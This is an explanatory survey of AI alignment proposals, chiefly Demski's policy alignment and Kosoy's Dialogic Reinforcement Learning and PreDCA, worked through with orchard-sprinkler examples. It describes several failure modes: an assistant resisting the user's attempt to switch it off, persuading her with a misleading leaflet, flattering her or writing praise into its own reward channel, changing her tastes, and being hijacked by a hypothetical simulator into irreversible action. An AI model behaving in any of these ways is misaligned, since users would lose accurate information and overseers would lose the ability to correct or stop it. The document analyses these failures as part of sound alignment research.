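At L = 81 her credence is also 90%, and the two rules give the same score. The rules recommend the same action whenever L is above 9. That is still a demanding standard, since an assistant that makes this forecast for 90% of the plans that would succeed and 10% of those that would fail has an L of exactly 9.

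The rules therefore conflict only when the user would still disagree after taking the assistant's forecast into account. She may have a good reason, such as knowing that the pump seizes up in the cold, which nobody ever wrote down. She may also just be stubborn, and policy alignment treats both cases alike.

### Why Demski prefers the user's credences

Demski mainly argues that a rational person wants a helper to do what she prefers it to do, and that her preferences already include her beliefs. He first called his proposal "policy approval" and renamed it at the suggestion of Wei Dai, a commenter on the post.

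Part of Demski's case is that policy alignment is unaffected by the Jeffrey-Bolker rotation, which changes a person's credences and utilities together but none of her preferences. The rule uses P_H and U_H only in combination, so the assistant never has to separate them. Demski and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sometimes call the combination a "probutility". A value-learning assistant does have to separate the two, because it keeps the utilities and replaces the credences. Demski agrees that an assistant should discount a user's mistakes, such as short-sighted choices, when it works out what she wants, but he doubts that it should discard her beliefs in the same way.

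One commenter replied that beliefs and wants clearly do differ in the real world, perhaps because probabilities change in response to new information and ideal utilities don't. But an observer of behaviour can't use this difference to tell Nadia's original credences and utilities from the rotated ones. If she learns that it is cloudy, her rotated credences change by Bayes' rule just as the original ones do, her rotated utilities stay the same, and both sets still imply the same choices. Asking her helps more, because one sincere answer of "50%" is enough to tell which set is hers. The rotation is therefore a strong argument for policy alignment when the assistant can only observe behaviour, but a weaker one when it can ask.

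Policy alignment also makes it easier for the user to stop the assistant. Suppose Nadia lands early and reaches for the switch while the sprinklers are running. The value-learning assistant calculates that letting her turn them off would lose 8 points, so it has a reason to stop her. Demski points out that a policy-aligned assistant can judge its own plan to be good and still conclude that people would prefer it to give way on principle. He adds that this conclusion isn't guaranteed, and suggests building in a strong bias towards it.

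### A digit of pi and a bargain with aliens

*Policy Alignment* gives three examples where the two rules give different results. In each, the value-learning assistant knows U_H exactly, so any failure comes from the beliefs it plans with.

The opening example adapts a puzzle called *counterfactual mugging*. Omega, an imaginary being that reliably predicts people's choices, tosses a coin. On tails, it asks you for $10. On heads, it pays you $100, but only if it predicts that you would have paid the $10 on tails. Before the toss, someone who would pay gains 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45 on average, while someone who would refuse gains nothing. But once the coin has landed tails, paying just costs $10.

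An *updateless* agent pays, because it picks the policy that scores best by the credences it started with and keeps to it whatever it later observes. Demski makes his value-learning assistant updateless too, so that nobody can blame its failure on a poor way of making decisions.

He then replaces the coin with a digit of pi. Suppose Omega asks for money if some distant digit is odd and pays out if it is even. The assistant has the first million digits in memory from the moment it starts up, so its initial credences already include the answer. If the digit is odd, the assistant sees a certain loss and refuses to pay. The user knows at most a hundred digits and thinks odd and even equally likely, so a policy of paying is worth $45 by her credences, and she would want the assistant to pay. If Omega approaches her instead, the value-learning assistant may try to prevent her from taking part.

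A commenter thought that stopping her was right, since the assistant knows she will lose money. A commenter also found it odd that a user would refuse if she knew the digit herself, but would want the assistant not to interfere if she knew only that the assistant knew it. Demski accepts that his example won't persuade anyone who thinks people should refuse in the original puzzle, and offers another. Omega puts $1,000 in a box if it predicts that the assistant will take half the money, and $10 if it predicts that the assistant will take everything. The assistant has in memory a short proof of what Omega does. A value-learning assistant treats the amount as settled, takes everything and gets $10. The user doesn't have the proof, and by her credences taking half brings $500 and taking everything brings $10, so a policy-aligned assistant could take half.

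The reply was that an assistant with a good decision theory would also get the $500 if the proof weren't among its initial beliefs. Demski agrees, but says that someone then has to decide which knowledge to leave out, and that leaving out too much causes other problems.

In Demski's next example, the assistant starts with the *Solomonoff distribution*, which favours worlds that a short computer program can describe and includes no information about ours in particular. A world whose program is ten bits shorter than our world's gets about a thousand times the probability. Omegas in some such world might offer to maximise U_H there if the assistant pursues alien values in most universes, including ours. An updateless assistant that started with this distribution could accept, and the user on Earth would get nothing she recognised as help. Under P_H, the assistant would accept only if people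 would approve of the deal. Demski doesn't think this exact scenario is likely, but he finds it quite plausible that some strange world would outweigh ours.

A commenter said that in both failures the assistant is just bad at maximising the right utility function. Demski replied that no assistant can maximise utility directly, because it can't see all the consequences of its actions. It has to maximise *expected* utility instead, which is a bad substitute if its initial credences are bad. He thinks the user's own credences are the natural starting point, because the assistant starts with too much knowledge in the pi example and too little in the alien example.

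These two examples matter mostly to people who already accept updateless reasoning. An assistant that updates on what it observes would dismiss the aliens as soon as it saw that it was on Earth. The remaining example does not depend on Omega. The assistant is convinced that a plan will have many good consequences, people are convinced that it will have many bad ones, and nobody has time to test who is right. The conflict is like the one over Nadia's orchard, but with more at stake. The value-learning assistant goes ahead with the plan, and the policy-aligned one does not. Demski concedes that a value-learning assistant might foresee such a conflict and set up safeguards, because people want a say in large decisions about their future. To do so, it would have to notice the danger in time.

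### The winning lottery ticket

The most natural objection to planning by the user's beliefs is that people want help from an AI system because it knows things they don't. One commenter argued that an assistant that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even if the user would object because she doesn't know that it knows them. This assumes that the assistant can't explain first, which would be better.

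Demski answers that it depends on what the user thinks of the assistant's beliefs about lottery tickets. If she thinks those beliefs are well calibrated, meaning that events the assistant calls 90% likely happen about 90% of the time, she will like the policy of buying in such cases, and a policy-aligned assistant will buy. If she thinks they are unreliable, she has no reason to want the ticket. He adds that it makes no sense for people to build a system that acts on beliefs they have good reason to distrust.

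The ticket is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because it costs so little. Suppose it costs $2 and the prize is $5 million. A user who thinks that only one in a thousand such claims by her assistant is true should still value the ticket at about $5,000, leaving aside her attitude to risk, so even very slight trust is enough to justify buying it. The rules would conflict if the assistant wanted to spend her savings on the numbers, but in that case her distrust looks like a sensible safeguard.

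Demski and the commenter still disagreed in principle. The commenter would be satisfied with an assistant that had the true utility function and somehow had perfectly accurate beliefs, even if it couldn't explain anything. Demski said that people would have no reason to trust such a system and might reasonably shut it down as overconfident. He wants people to have a good argument that their assistant has their interests in mind. The two largely agreed about practice, because the commenter didn't think anyone could build the perfect version and generally favoured approaches like Demski's.

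Another commenter said that a helper limited to "my pre-existing guesses about desirable actions" would be no use. Demski replied that the assistant can still find plans its user would never think of, because it can search further than she can for plans that score best by her own credences and utilities. It can also plan using any other source of beliefs that she trusts more than herself. For example, a manager who trusts a planning program could have the assistant run it on her scheduling problems and pass on the answers. If she suspected that the program's plans would meet her instructions but cause trouble elsewhere, the assistant wouldn't use it. Demski admits that the manager could easily be wrong about which programs to trust.

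The commenter wasn't convinced. The user might approve of "tell me the right answer", but the assistant has to give a specific answer, and her credence that this answer is right may be tiny. Suppose Nadia has forgotten the four-digit code to her safe. Her credence that it is 7304 is 1 in 10,000, so saying "7304" seems nearly worthless to her. Demski's formula already partly answers this objection, because it uses her credence that the code is 7304 *given* that a program she trusts has returned 7304, which could be 99%. He promised to try to write up a proof that the assistant could do what he thought it could.

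This works only if she can form a view about the state the assistant is in. She can in the example with a safe and one trusted program. But e may include a vast stream of data with parts that no person could understand, and then she has no credences that depend on it. Demski suggests that the assistant should choose among compact descriptions of its policy that people can follow. He isn't satisfied with this, because even a short program can be too hard for people to understand, and because it is unclear what it would mean to describe a policy to people correctly. This seems to me the most serious gap in the proposal, because the assistant can use its greater knowledge only where the user has some view about how reliable that knowledge is.

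### Poor beliefs, and whether they are worth keeping

Human beliefs may also be too poor to plan by. Demski thinks this is partly true. P_H includes a person's views about how to learn, so an assistant that plans by it will mostly act as if it had updated on a great deal of evidence. If people can learn almost anything eventually, this solves much of the problem, but not incoherence. A user whose stated probabilities are inconsistent has no single P_H, and the assistant must work out which of her answers to treat as mistakes. Policy alignment therefore avoids the ambiguity that arises with perfectly rational users, but not the larger ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found for users who make mistakes.

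Wei Dai doubted that P_H contains anything "real" that an assistant should learn and use uncritically. He was very confused about what his own credences should be, and might change them in many different ways if someone solved a few philosophical problems for him. He thought the choice between the rules depends on what probabilities are. If they measure something objective, such as how much existence each possible world has, the assistant should use its greater intellect to find the correct ones. If they measure how much a person cares about each possible world, perhaps the assistant should learn and use the user's probabilities.

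Demski replied that if a person knows he is confused, his credences would shift a lot if he heard a good philosophical argument. An assistant that planned by those credences would allow for this and might work hard to find such arguments. But Demski said he accepts policy alignment only as far as he accepts updateless decision theory, "which is not entirely". He doubts that anyone's credences at one moment are worth locking in forever, which is a substantial concession because the formula relies on a fixed P_H.

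### Explaining and persuading

If the assistant can explain its plan, Nadia may change her mind, and the two rules will then lead to the same plan. A commenter warned that policy alignment would then become "alignment to a thing that I can manipulate", since an assistant that needs her approval could get it by changing what she believes.

How serious this is depends on whether the assistant scores the explanation by her credences before or after she reads it. Suppose it can send her a leaflet that will convince her the plan is 90% likely to succeed, whether or not the pump is sound. If the assistant uses the credences she will have after reading, sending the leaflet and running the sprinklers scores +8 regardless of the pump's condition. If it uses her current credences, the leaflet scores −8, because she still thinks the plan is 90% likely to fail and the leaflet would commit her to it.

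An honest test of the pump, by contrast, is worth +1 by her present credences. She gives it a 10% chance of showing that the plan will work, in which case she gains 10, and a 90% chance of showing that it won't, in which case she leaves the sprinklers off and loses nothing. Scoring by her present credences therefore rewards informing her and penalises talking her round, which seems right.

The protection depends on how well she understands persuasion. If she wrongly believes that a leaflet could convince her only if it were true, she will score the leaflet at +1 as well, and the assistant can send it with her approval.

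### Asking when the rules diverge

One commenter, if forced to choose, would build an assistant that maximises human utility according to its own beliefs but asks for clarification when the result diverges too much from policy alignment. This is probably close to what most people would want. The assistant wouldn't bother Nadia about small differences, but it would message her before doing anything she would strongly oppose.

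An assistant that asks the user when the two rules diverge is harder to build than one that follows either rule alone. It needs an estimate of P_H to notice the divergence and a separate estimate of U_H to follow value learning the rest of the time, so it loses the advantage of not having to tell them apart. It also needs a rule for acting on the answer. If Nadia hears the forecast and still says no, an assistant that obeys her is practising policy alignment in exactly the cases where the choice matters, and if it overrules her, her answer makes no difference. And it needs a default for when she is on a plane and can't be reached. When a mistake would be hard to undo, her credences seem the safer default, because she would at least have agreed to leave the sprinklers off.

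Policy alignment also relies on P_A to estimate what the user believes and wants. Demski concedes that a bad estimate could bring back the disagreement the rule was meant to prevent. Suppose the assistant isn't sure whether Nadia's credence in success, given its forecast, would be 10% or 90%, and it gives the higher figure a probability of 0.8. Running the sprinklers then scores 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−8) = 4.8, so the assistant turns them on. If her credence was actually 10%, it has done what the value-learning assistant would have done.

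Demski thinks the concern is still smaller, because the assistant uses P_A only to estimate P_H and U_H. It won't carry out a plan that it knows people strongly disagree with, whereas a value-learning assistant will. Errors about a user are also often easier to find. The assistant can check what Nadia thinks of the pump with one message, but it may have to risk the blossom to check the pump itself.

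Demski later came to think he had framed the proposal badly by emphasising beliefs over the concepts people think with, which made it easy to imagine that an assistant's beliefs are about the same things as the user's, just more accurate.

### Planning by question and answer

Kosoy's Dialogic Reinforcement Learning gives the assistant a way to collect the user's beliefs, which policy alignment requires. In her first, preliminary description, she proposes a *subjective regret bound* as the main criterion of success. In the long run, the assistant should do about as well as the best plan. The regret is subjective because the user's own knowledge and utilities determine which plan is best.

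The assistant learns what the user believes by asking her questions in a formal language, such as what probability she gives to a statement or what value she expects a quantity to have. Important questions would be too complicated for anyone to read in that form, so each one comes with an explanation in plain words. The user first judges whether the explanation fairly represents the formal question, and answers only if it does and she is able to answer. Over time, the two build a shared vocabulary, defining new terms using old ones.

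A question can also mislead or manipulate. Kosoy's main defence is *quantilization*, picking at random from the best-scoring fraction of options instead of always taking the top one. Suppose one question in a hundred is useful and one in a million is malicious. If the assistant picks from the top 1%, the chance of a malicious question is at most 1 in 10,000, even if malicious questions score highest. Over a thousand questions the risk could still add up to nearly 10%, so the method works only if malicious questions are very rare or the assistant learns to avoid them, which Kosoy expects it to do as it goes. She also suggests having the assistant rebut each of its own explanations, so that the user sees both sides.

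In its other actions, the assistant starts from a *baseline policy* that is fairly safe, such as doing nothing or imitating a person, and departs from it only as it learns what is safe. If the user contradicts herself, it points out the contradiction and asks her to resolve it. If she changes her mind, it goes by the later answer.

Kosoy also replies to the worry that a user's limited knowledge would hold the assistant back. A user's beliefs can refer to computations that she can't carry out herself. Nadia may believe that a detailed simulation would correctly predict whether the ice will protect her blossom, without knowing what it would predict. The assistant can run the simulation and act on the result while still planning by her beliefs. This resembles Demski's trusted program and shares its weakness, which is that she may trust the wrong simulation.

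### A user who changes her mind

People often change their minds for reasons that don't fit Bayes' rule, and then there is no fixed P_H to plan by. In a later revision, Kosoy treats the situation as a game with one player for each possible history of the assistant's actions and observations. Each player chooses the assistant's next action and judges the whole outcome by what the user believes and wants at that point. The assistant aims for an equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. The assistant's regret is the sum of the players' shortfalls from equilibrium over the histories that actually occur.

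Suppose the assistant has an offer for the sprinklers on Monday, when Nadia's credence in them is 10%, and the offer is worth 0.5 to her. The frost is due on Wednesday, when that day's player will decide whether to run them. If she expects to learn the truth about the pump by then, keeping the sprinklers is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 by her Monday beliefs, so Monday's player keeps them. If she expects a salesman to talk her into running them regardless, keeping them is worth −8, so Monday's player sells. The assistant therefore leaves decisions to the user's future self to the extent that she now expects her beliefs to improve.

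To handle this, the original scheme had the assistant ask for a binding answer just before any irreversible step. The revision makes that request unnecessary. It also gives some protection against a danger in plans that rely on predicting what a user will say after long reflection. By then, a hostile AI might have taken control and be writing the user's answers. If Nadia knows this could happen, her present beliefs allow for it, and an assistant that plans by those beliefs will allow for it too.

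Kosoy gives each player its own reward function, and the user may be unsure what her current one is. Her stated wants can therefore change in two ways. Nadia might believe that she dislikes cider apples, then try one and discover that she likes them. Her belief about her reward function becomes more accurate, but the function stays the same. Or the assistant might give her cider every evening until her tastes change, which changes the function itself. Monday's player scores the future by Monday's reward function, so it benefits from the discovery but has no reason to want the change in tastes. In equilibrium, the assistant encourages such discoveries and avoids changing the user's reward function.

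The incentive looks right, but the assistant still has to tell the two kinds of change apart, and Nadia says "I like cider apples" in both cases. Unless it knows how she came to say so, it has to rely on its assumptions about how tastes form.

### Translating the user's "what if"

To plan by Nadia's beliefs, the assistant needs to know what she thinks would happen if it acted in various ways. But from her point of view, she chose its program, and everything it does afterwards results from that choice. Kosoy therefore represents her beliefs as a function that takes a policy the assistant might have and gives the probabilities of what would happen under it.

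She converts this into something the assistant can plan with by adding an imaginary opponent called Murphy. Murphy guesses the assistant's policy, and the world then behaves as the user believes it would under that policy. If the assistant ever departs from the guess, it enters "Nirvana", a state with the highest possible reward forever. The assistant picks the policy that does best against Murphy's worst guess. In Demski's box problem, the possible results are:

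| | Murphy guesses "take half" | Murphy guesses "take everything" |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant takes half | $500 | Nirvana |
| The assistant takes everything | Nirvana | $10 |

A wrong guess would send the assistant to Nirvana, so the worst Murphy can do is guess correctly. Taking half guarantees $500 and taking everything guarantees $10, so the assistant takes half, as the user would want. Kosoy notes that the assistant also inherits the user's degree of updatelessness. If Nadia thinks of herself as choosing the assistant's program before she knows the digit of pi, the assistant will plan from that point too. An assistant that acts partly at random needs a more complicated version with statistical tests. When a reader called Nirvana distasteful, Kosoy said she wasn't sure she liked it either and would be interested in a solution without it.

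### When the user's beliefs don't fit the model

All of this depends on *realizability*, the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses the assistant can represent. If Nadia's beliefs are too complex for the assistant to model accurately, the regret bound does not apply. Kosoy worries most about systems of middling ability, which could be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe without being able to work out that they should avoid it.

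She therefore adds a bound on harm, which has to hold even when the assistant can't model the user. She compares two futures, using some event S that the assistant could observe, such as the arrival of a better assistant. Until S, the assistant follows the baseline policy in the first future and its learning algorithm in the second. After S, it follows the policy that is best by the user's beliefs in both. The *dangerousness* of the algorithm is the expected utility of the first future minus that of the second.

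Suppose doing nothing in the orchard this year yields 5, and the best policy in later years would yield another 50. An assistant that cuts down the trees and sells the wood gets 8 this year and leaves nothing for its successor. It gets 3 more this year than doing nothing would, but its dangerousness is 55 − 8 = 47. An assistant that wastes a little water while it learns gets only 4 this year but leaves the trees standing, so its dangerousness is 55 − 54 = 1. The definition includes the event S to account for assistants like the first, which do no harm now but destroy opportunities that a better system could have used.

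The bound also limits how much an assistant can resist being switched off. If the baseline is to comply and the user's stated beliefs favour a shutdown, doing something irreversible to stop her would be very dangerous by this measure, and holding out for long would lose too much reward. An assistant with low dangerousness might delay briefly without damaging anything, but would then comply.

Kosoy isn't sure that any useful assistant can satisfy the bound. An assistant might do so by testing its predictions of the user's answers on randomly drawn questions, taking only the actions those answers show to be safe, and otherwise keeping to the baseline. But she says the bound looks infeasible if the scheme also needs rebuttals to keep its explanations honest, because the assistant can never rule out that some rebuttal it hasn't thought of would change the user's answer. The scheme is also still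 theoretical. Kosoy has posed a much simplified version as an open problem, in which one of a known set of hypotheses is the user's true belief and the assistant must find a nearly optimal action by asking few questions. If every answer halved the list, ten questions would be enough for a thousand hypotheses, but real questions may go unanswered, and in her version some end the game with no reward.

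In Dialogic Reinforcement Learning, the user is whoever answers the assistant's questions. By 2023, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy was describing a different protocol for learning and acting on a user's values, Physicalist Superimitation, which she had earlier called PreDCA.

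## How a decision procedure can pick out its user

Treating whoever answers the questions as the user works well enough when one person sits at one keyboard, but an assistant that plans with a formal model of the world needs a more exact instruction. Its model also contains relatives, cats, other computers and perhaps distant planets, and to follow the instruction "serve the user", it has to identify which of the things in its model is the user. If it chooses the wrong one, it will estimate the beliefs of something other than the user, however good its methods are. Kosoy designed PreDCA, short for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance, partly to solve this problem.

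### Whoever writes to the input channel

The simplest instruction is to serve whoever writes to the assistant's input channel, such as a keyboard. Suppose Nadia's brother borrows her laptop and types that there is no chance of frost tonight. Her assistant takes this as her opinion, lowers its estimate of her credence in frost, and leaves the sprinklers off. A password would keep her brother out, but it wouldn't help if the assistant itself could affect what arrives through the channel.

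An assistant that measures its success by typed messages has a reason to interfere with them. Suppose each "well done" is worth one point and honest work earns five points a day. Flattery might earn eight, and a short script that writes "well done" into the channel would earn thousands. Similarly, an assistant that earns points for predicting Nadia's answers can earn more by talking her into opinions that are easier to predict.

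In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel describe a failure that involves no tampering with the keyboard. The laws of physics don't specify where in the universe an assistant is. To predict what will appear on the assistant's input channel, a hypothesis also needs a *bridge rule*, which translates the state of the world into the assistant's observations. Bridge rules can be long, and an assistant that favours simple hypotheses gives less weight to a hypothesis with a long bridge rule.

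Suppose the laws of our world take 400 bits to describe, and the bridge rule to Nadia's keyboard takes 600. Mu, a superintelligent being in some hypothetical universe, could simulate the assistant's surroundings in a way that makes the simulated keyboard easy to find. If the laws of Mu's universe take 500 bits and the bridge rule to the simulated keyboard takes 470, the simulation hypothesis is 30 bits shorter than the true one and starts out about a billion times as probable. Both hypotheses predict the same messages from Nadia until a moment that Mu chooses, so nothing she types before then can correct the error. The assistant concludes that the sender is Mu's creation, and at the chosen moment the assistant does something irreversible in the real world for Mu's benefit.

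Kosoy and Appel note that this attack works only if the assistant can predict Mu's motives in some detail. An assistant that can't predict what beings in other universes want is therefore safe from it, but a far more capable one might not be.

Even if the AI has the right hypothesis, "the person behind the channel" is vague. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives an example in which sensors on a person's muscles send signals to an AI. The AI might learn to refer to the muscles or only to the sensors. What counts as the person's inputs and outputs is also unclear. They could be light on the retina and muscle movements, or electrical signals at the surface of the brain, and her inner monologue might count too.

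### Which programs a universe runs

PreDCA doesn't need a channel because it treats the user as a program that the universe runs. A program here is anything that turns inputs into outputs by some rule, including whatever a human brain does. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, the theory behind PreDCA, offers a way to tell which programs a given universe runs.

A hypothesis in this theory describes the physical world and the outputs of programs together, so the assistant can check whether the world would look different if a program had a different output. For example, a pocket calculator shows 56 when someone enters 7 × 8. If the multiplication program returned 54 instead, the display would show 54, so the world is running that program. A paving stone would look the same either way, so it is no evidence that the program is running.

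The link between a program's output and the world can be probabilistic. Suppose a lamp lights up with probability 0.9 if a program outputs 1, and with probability 0.2 if it outputs 0. In both cases, the lamp has at least a 0.2 probability of being lit and at least a 0.1 probability of being unlit, so the two cases overlap by 0.3. Kosoy and Appel prove that the probability that the program isn't running is at most this overlap. They call the general calculation the *bridge transform*. It can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't, because a closer look at even a paving stone might reveal a tiny calculator inside.

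"Infra-Bayesian" means that a hypothesis can allow a range of probabilities without favouring any value in it. This lets the assistant consider what would happen if a program's output were different. With ordinary single-valued probabilities, the bridge transform wrongly implies that nearly every program is always running.

The assistant locates itself the same way, by working out where its own source code runs. Its hypotheses need no bridge rule, so Mu gains nothing by offering a shorter bridge rule.

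### What makes a program an agent

A universe runs many programs that nobody would call a user, such as the one in the calculator, so PreDCA needs a test for agency. For a program and a utility function U, define

g = −log₂ Pr(a random policy does at least as well by U as the program's own policy)

If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well, g is 10. The program's score for a utility function U is g − K(U), where K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of U in bits. A program with a high score for some utility function counts as an agent, and the utility function with the highest score is the best guess at its goal.

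The penalty for complexity is meant to exclude the absurd explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann constructed. Suppose Sam's policy takes 40 bits to describe. Kosoy and Appel suggest drawing the random policies from a distribution that favours simple ones, so let his exact policy come up with a probability of 1 in 2⁴⁰. Some illustrative scores are:

| What Sam supposedly wants | Random policies that do at least as well | g | K(U) | Score |
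|---|---|---|---|---|
| To stay dry without carrying an umbrella for nothing | 1 in 2³⁰ | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Nothing | All | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| To do exactly what he does | 1 in 2⁴⁰ | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| To get wet | Nearly all | 0 | 13 | −13 |

Each extra bit of score doubles a utility function's probability, so wanting to stay dry is about 260,000 times as probable as wanting to do exactly what he does.

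The result depends on how the random policies are drawn. If they were arbitrary sequences of 1,000 yes-or-no choices, the chance of one matching all of Sam's choices would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and a utility function that simply favors doing exactly what he does would score 960. A sensible utility function could easily score less, because Sam sometimes makes mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still holds, but the test adds the assumption that people are fairly good at getting what they want. This is doubtful for the man who smokes every day while wishing to quit. His conduct would score better on a utility function that favours smoking. Kosoy speculates that a suitable version of the measure would treat some of a person's mental life as part of the program's inputs and outputs, so that the smoker's regrets would also be evidence.

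Commenters on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* found other weaknesses. Kosoy had conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour determines its utility function almost uniquely. One reader pointed out that a Go player's winning strategy would stay the same if the utility of some weird position changed from −1 to −1.01. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false as stated, since an agent's behaviour doesn't reveal what it thinks of the consequences of an action it never takes. Another reader argued that a very short program can be an excellent optimiser and still get a low score, because a simple policy contributes few bits. Kosoy replied that she regards this version of the measure as a toy model, and that a realistic one would also account for computing time.

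### A programmer, her cat and a distant civilisation

After finding the agents in a hypothesis, the assistant looks for its *precursors*, the ones that could have prevented it from existing. An agent is a precursor if there is some policy that, had the agent followed it, would have kept the assistant's source code from ever running.

Suppose Ines starts an assistant while her cat sleeps beside the computer. Ines is a precursor because she could have gone to bed instead. The cat, if it scores high enough to count as an agent, is a precursor because it could have chewed through the power cable. Ines's mother is also a precursor, as is a civilisation fifty light years away that could have invaded Earth long ago. An agent that exists only because of what the assistant does is not a precursor, so the assistant can't create someone easier to please and serve them instead.

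The assistant then classifies the precursors as benign, malign or irrelevant. It should classify Ines and her mother as benign, and the cat and the civilisation as irrelevant. If a hypothesis contains a malign precursor, such as Mu, the assistant discards the whole hypothesis.

Kosoy's rough outline has the assistant discard any hypothesis with a precursor that is definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. If the distant civilisation exists, this rule would discard the true hypothesis. The category of irrelevant precursors avoids this problem, but only if the classifier can distinguish a civilisation that runs simulations from one that does not.

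In the first version of PreDCA, the assistant then served a combination of the utility functions of all its human precursors, which could include most people who ever lived. To single out the user, Kosoy proposed choosing the nearest precursor. The assistant's *future cone* contains everything it could have influenced since it started. The *past cone* of a later time t contains everything that could have influenced the assistant by then. The assistant could have influenced an agent in both cones, and that agent could have influenced it in return by time t. The nearest precursor is the first to fall in both cones as t increases.

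Ines is the nearest of the four, because she reads the first line on the screen and types a reply within three seconds. The cat may take a minute to notice the fan's noise and walk across the keyboard. Reaching Ines's mother takes a phone call, and a signal to the civilisation and back takes at least 100 years.

The cat might be quicker on another evening, so Kosoy also measures how much information gets through. *Mutual information* is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If the assistant prints one of 1,024 words at random and Ines reads it, her observations carry 10 bits of information about the word. If half the words turn the screen bright and the other half turn it dark, and the cat notices only that difference, its observations carry 1 bit. Information passing from Ines to the assistant is harder to assess, because the assistant's camera can't register every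 nerve signal from her brain. Kosoy therefore suggests fixing t at a value where only the user should be in the overlap, and choosing the agent that stays in it at the highest threshold of mutual information.

Physicalist Superimitation, the later version, also relies on this short causal loop. The assistant starts up in a room with one user, who sees everything it outputs, and it observes much of what she does. Kosoy warns that designers would have to set the threshold for agency carefully and keep other agents out of the room, or risk "the AI version of 'The Fly'", a reference to the film in which a scientist merges with an insect.

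In this version, the assistant discards any hypothesis that contains no user or more than one. That works for Ines at her desk, but a smart speaker in a family kitchen might have several people equally close to it, and the assistant would then discard the true hypothesis. Kosoy leaves the extension to groups as an exercise for the reader.

### Wants from the past

The assistant infers the user's utility function from the program that was running before the assistant could affect her. This removes the incentive that spoiled the input-channel answer. If the assistant flatters Ines tomorrow or changes her tastes, the utility function it is maximising stays the same, because it is the one she has this evening.

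The assistant looks only at Ines's past, but the program it infers from that past also determines what she would do in situations she has never faced, including how she would respond to a new argument. However, the evidence is limited, and many programs fit it. The later version would probably choose between equivalent programs by the length of their descriptions, which is again an assumption.

Kosoy lists the resulting lack of deference among her main concerns. Once the assistant is confident that it has identified its user correctly, it defers to her only as far as the inferred utility function requires. If Ines says next year that the assistant has misunderstood her, it treats her complaint only as evidence about what she wanted this evening. Under Dialogic Reinforcement Learning, by contrast, her later answer would override the earlier one.

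She replies that researchers have specified *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to accept correction, so poorly that it is hard to know what a solution would look like. She suggests that good tools for inspecting the assistant's reasoning would ease the concern, and designers could combine the scheme with a bound on harm like the one in her earlier proposal. Inspection would help most before Ines starts the assistant, because she may need its cooperation to change anything afterwards.

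### Would the assistant come to share the user's beliefs?

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* defines alignment as essentially Demski's policy alignment. But in its simplest form, Physicalist Superimitation has the assistant plan with its own prior, so the assistant is aligned by this definition only if it reaches beliefs that the user would also have reached with the same evidence.

Kosoy's *Physicalist Agreement Conjecture* is that two agents in the same universe will converge on similar beliefs if both reason by infra-Bayesian physicalism, start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. It resembles Aumann's theorem on agreement between people who share a prior.

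The conjecture would fail for agents that reason from their own vantage point. Suppose Alice is a head of government and Bob is her driver. A simulator has more reason to simulate someone influential, so Alice gives more credence to being in a simulation than Bob does. For physicalist agents this difference should disappear. Alice sees Bob every day, so a simulation of her experience must include a detailed simulation of him. Bob knows this and expects to be in the same simulation, so he gives the idea about as much credence as she does.

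If the conjecture is true, Ines's assistant will settle on hypotheses that contain her in a causal loop that marks her as the user. Any remaining difference between its beliefs and hers would come from its better reasoning. The assistant could use P_A and still satisfy policy alignment, without first extracting P_H from her words and actions. Mu would also be much less able to interfere, because the assistant would be convinced only by simulation hypotheses that Ines should believe too.

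An earlier version of the conjecture may be circular. Kosoy thought the theorem might also require the two agents to have similar utility functions. But the assistant's utility function is whatever it infers Ines's to be, so the two match only if the assistant has already found the right user and understood her. The theorem would then assume the important part of the agreement it was meant to guarantee. Kosoy hopes the circularity can be resolved as it is in certain prisoner's dilemmas between computer programs, where each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that both then cooperate, although each one's choice depends on the other's. The 2023 version of the conjecture doesn't mention utility functions, but nobody has proved either version.

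The method also has to apply to people. Kosoy says it is unclear whether a human user reasons as a physicalist agent, and how similar the user's prior would be to the assistant's. She compares the difference between the priors to the difference between two programming languages used to measure simplicity. If every mistake were reversible, enough evidence would make this difference unimportant, but it matters when some mistakes are permanent, though she thinks perhaps not critically.

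### Hostile simulations and other gaps

Hostile simulations remain a concern even if the agreement conjecture is true. Mu might fool the assistant with a rough simulation of Ines, even though Ines would not recognise it as herself and would have no reason to believe she was in it. Kosoy doubts that a rough simulation could stay indistinguishable from reality for long, and suggests making the agent detector accept rough simulations of the user if necessary. She also concedes that a hostile simulation might make a malign agent the nearest precursor. The assistant therefore probably still needs a classifier, even if it chooses the nearest agent.

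She has no concrete plan for building that classifier, because it would require knowledge from outside computer science. The available clues are a program's agency score, how much computing power it uses, neuroscience findings about human brains, and knowledge of other AI systems.

The definition of a precursor also has a gap that affects the most obvious case. Suppose that, under some hypothesis, Ines is certain to start the assistant. "Ines goes to bed instead" contradicts that hypothesis, so there is no consistent world in which to check whether the assistant's code runs, and Ines doesn't qualify as a precursor. Kosoy proposes also examining vaguer versions of the hypothesis that aren't much more complicated, in the hope that one of them leaves Ines's choice open. Kosoy still lists major conceptual holes in the definition as a main worry, and thinks only further mathematical work can settle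 it.

A reader also objected that hostile agents might hide in places other than hypotheses. A realistic assistant can't check every hypothesis, so it would use shortcuts to search for good ones. Those shortcuts might favour hypotheses that model Ines slightly wrongly, in a way that changes what the assistant does. Kosoy answered that the assistant should use an algorithm that mathematicians have proved, or at least conjectured, converges on the right hypothesis. That would meet the objection, but no such algorithm exists yet for this kind of assistant.

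### Revisions to the theory

The original theory requires that, by an agent's preferences, running more programs never makes things worse. Kosoy and Appel call this restriction the *monotonicity principle*. For an agent that cares only about itself, death has to be the worst possible outcome, and an extra copy of itself can never be bad. Most people think some lives would be worse than no life at all, so the theory couldn't represent their preferences. If Ines wanted to prevent a simulation of someone in agony, her assistant would have to ignore or misread that wish.

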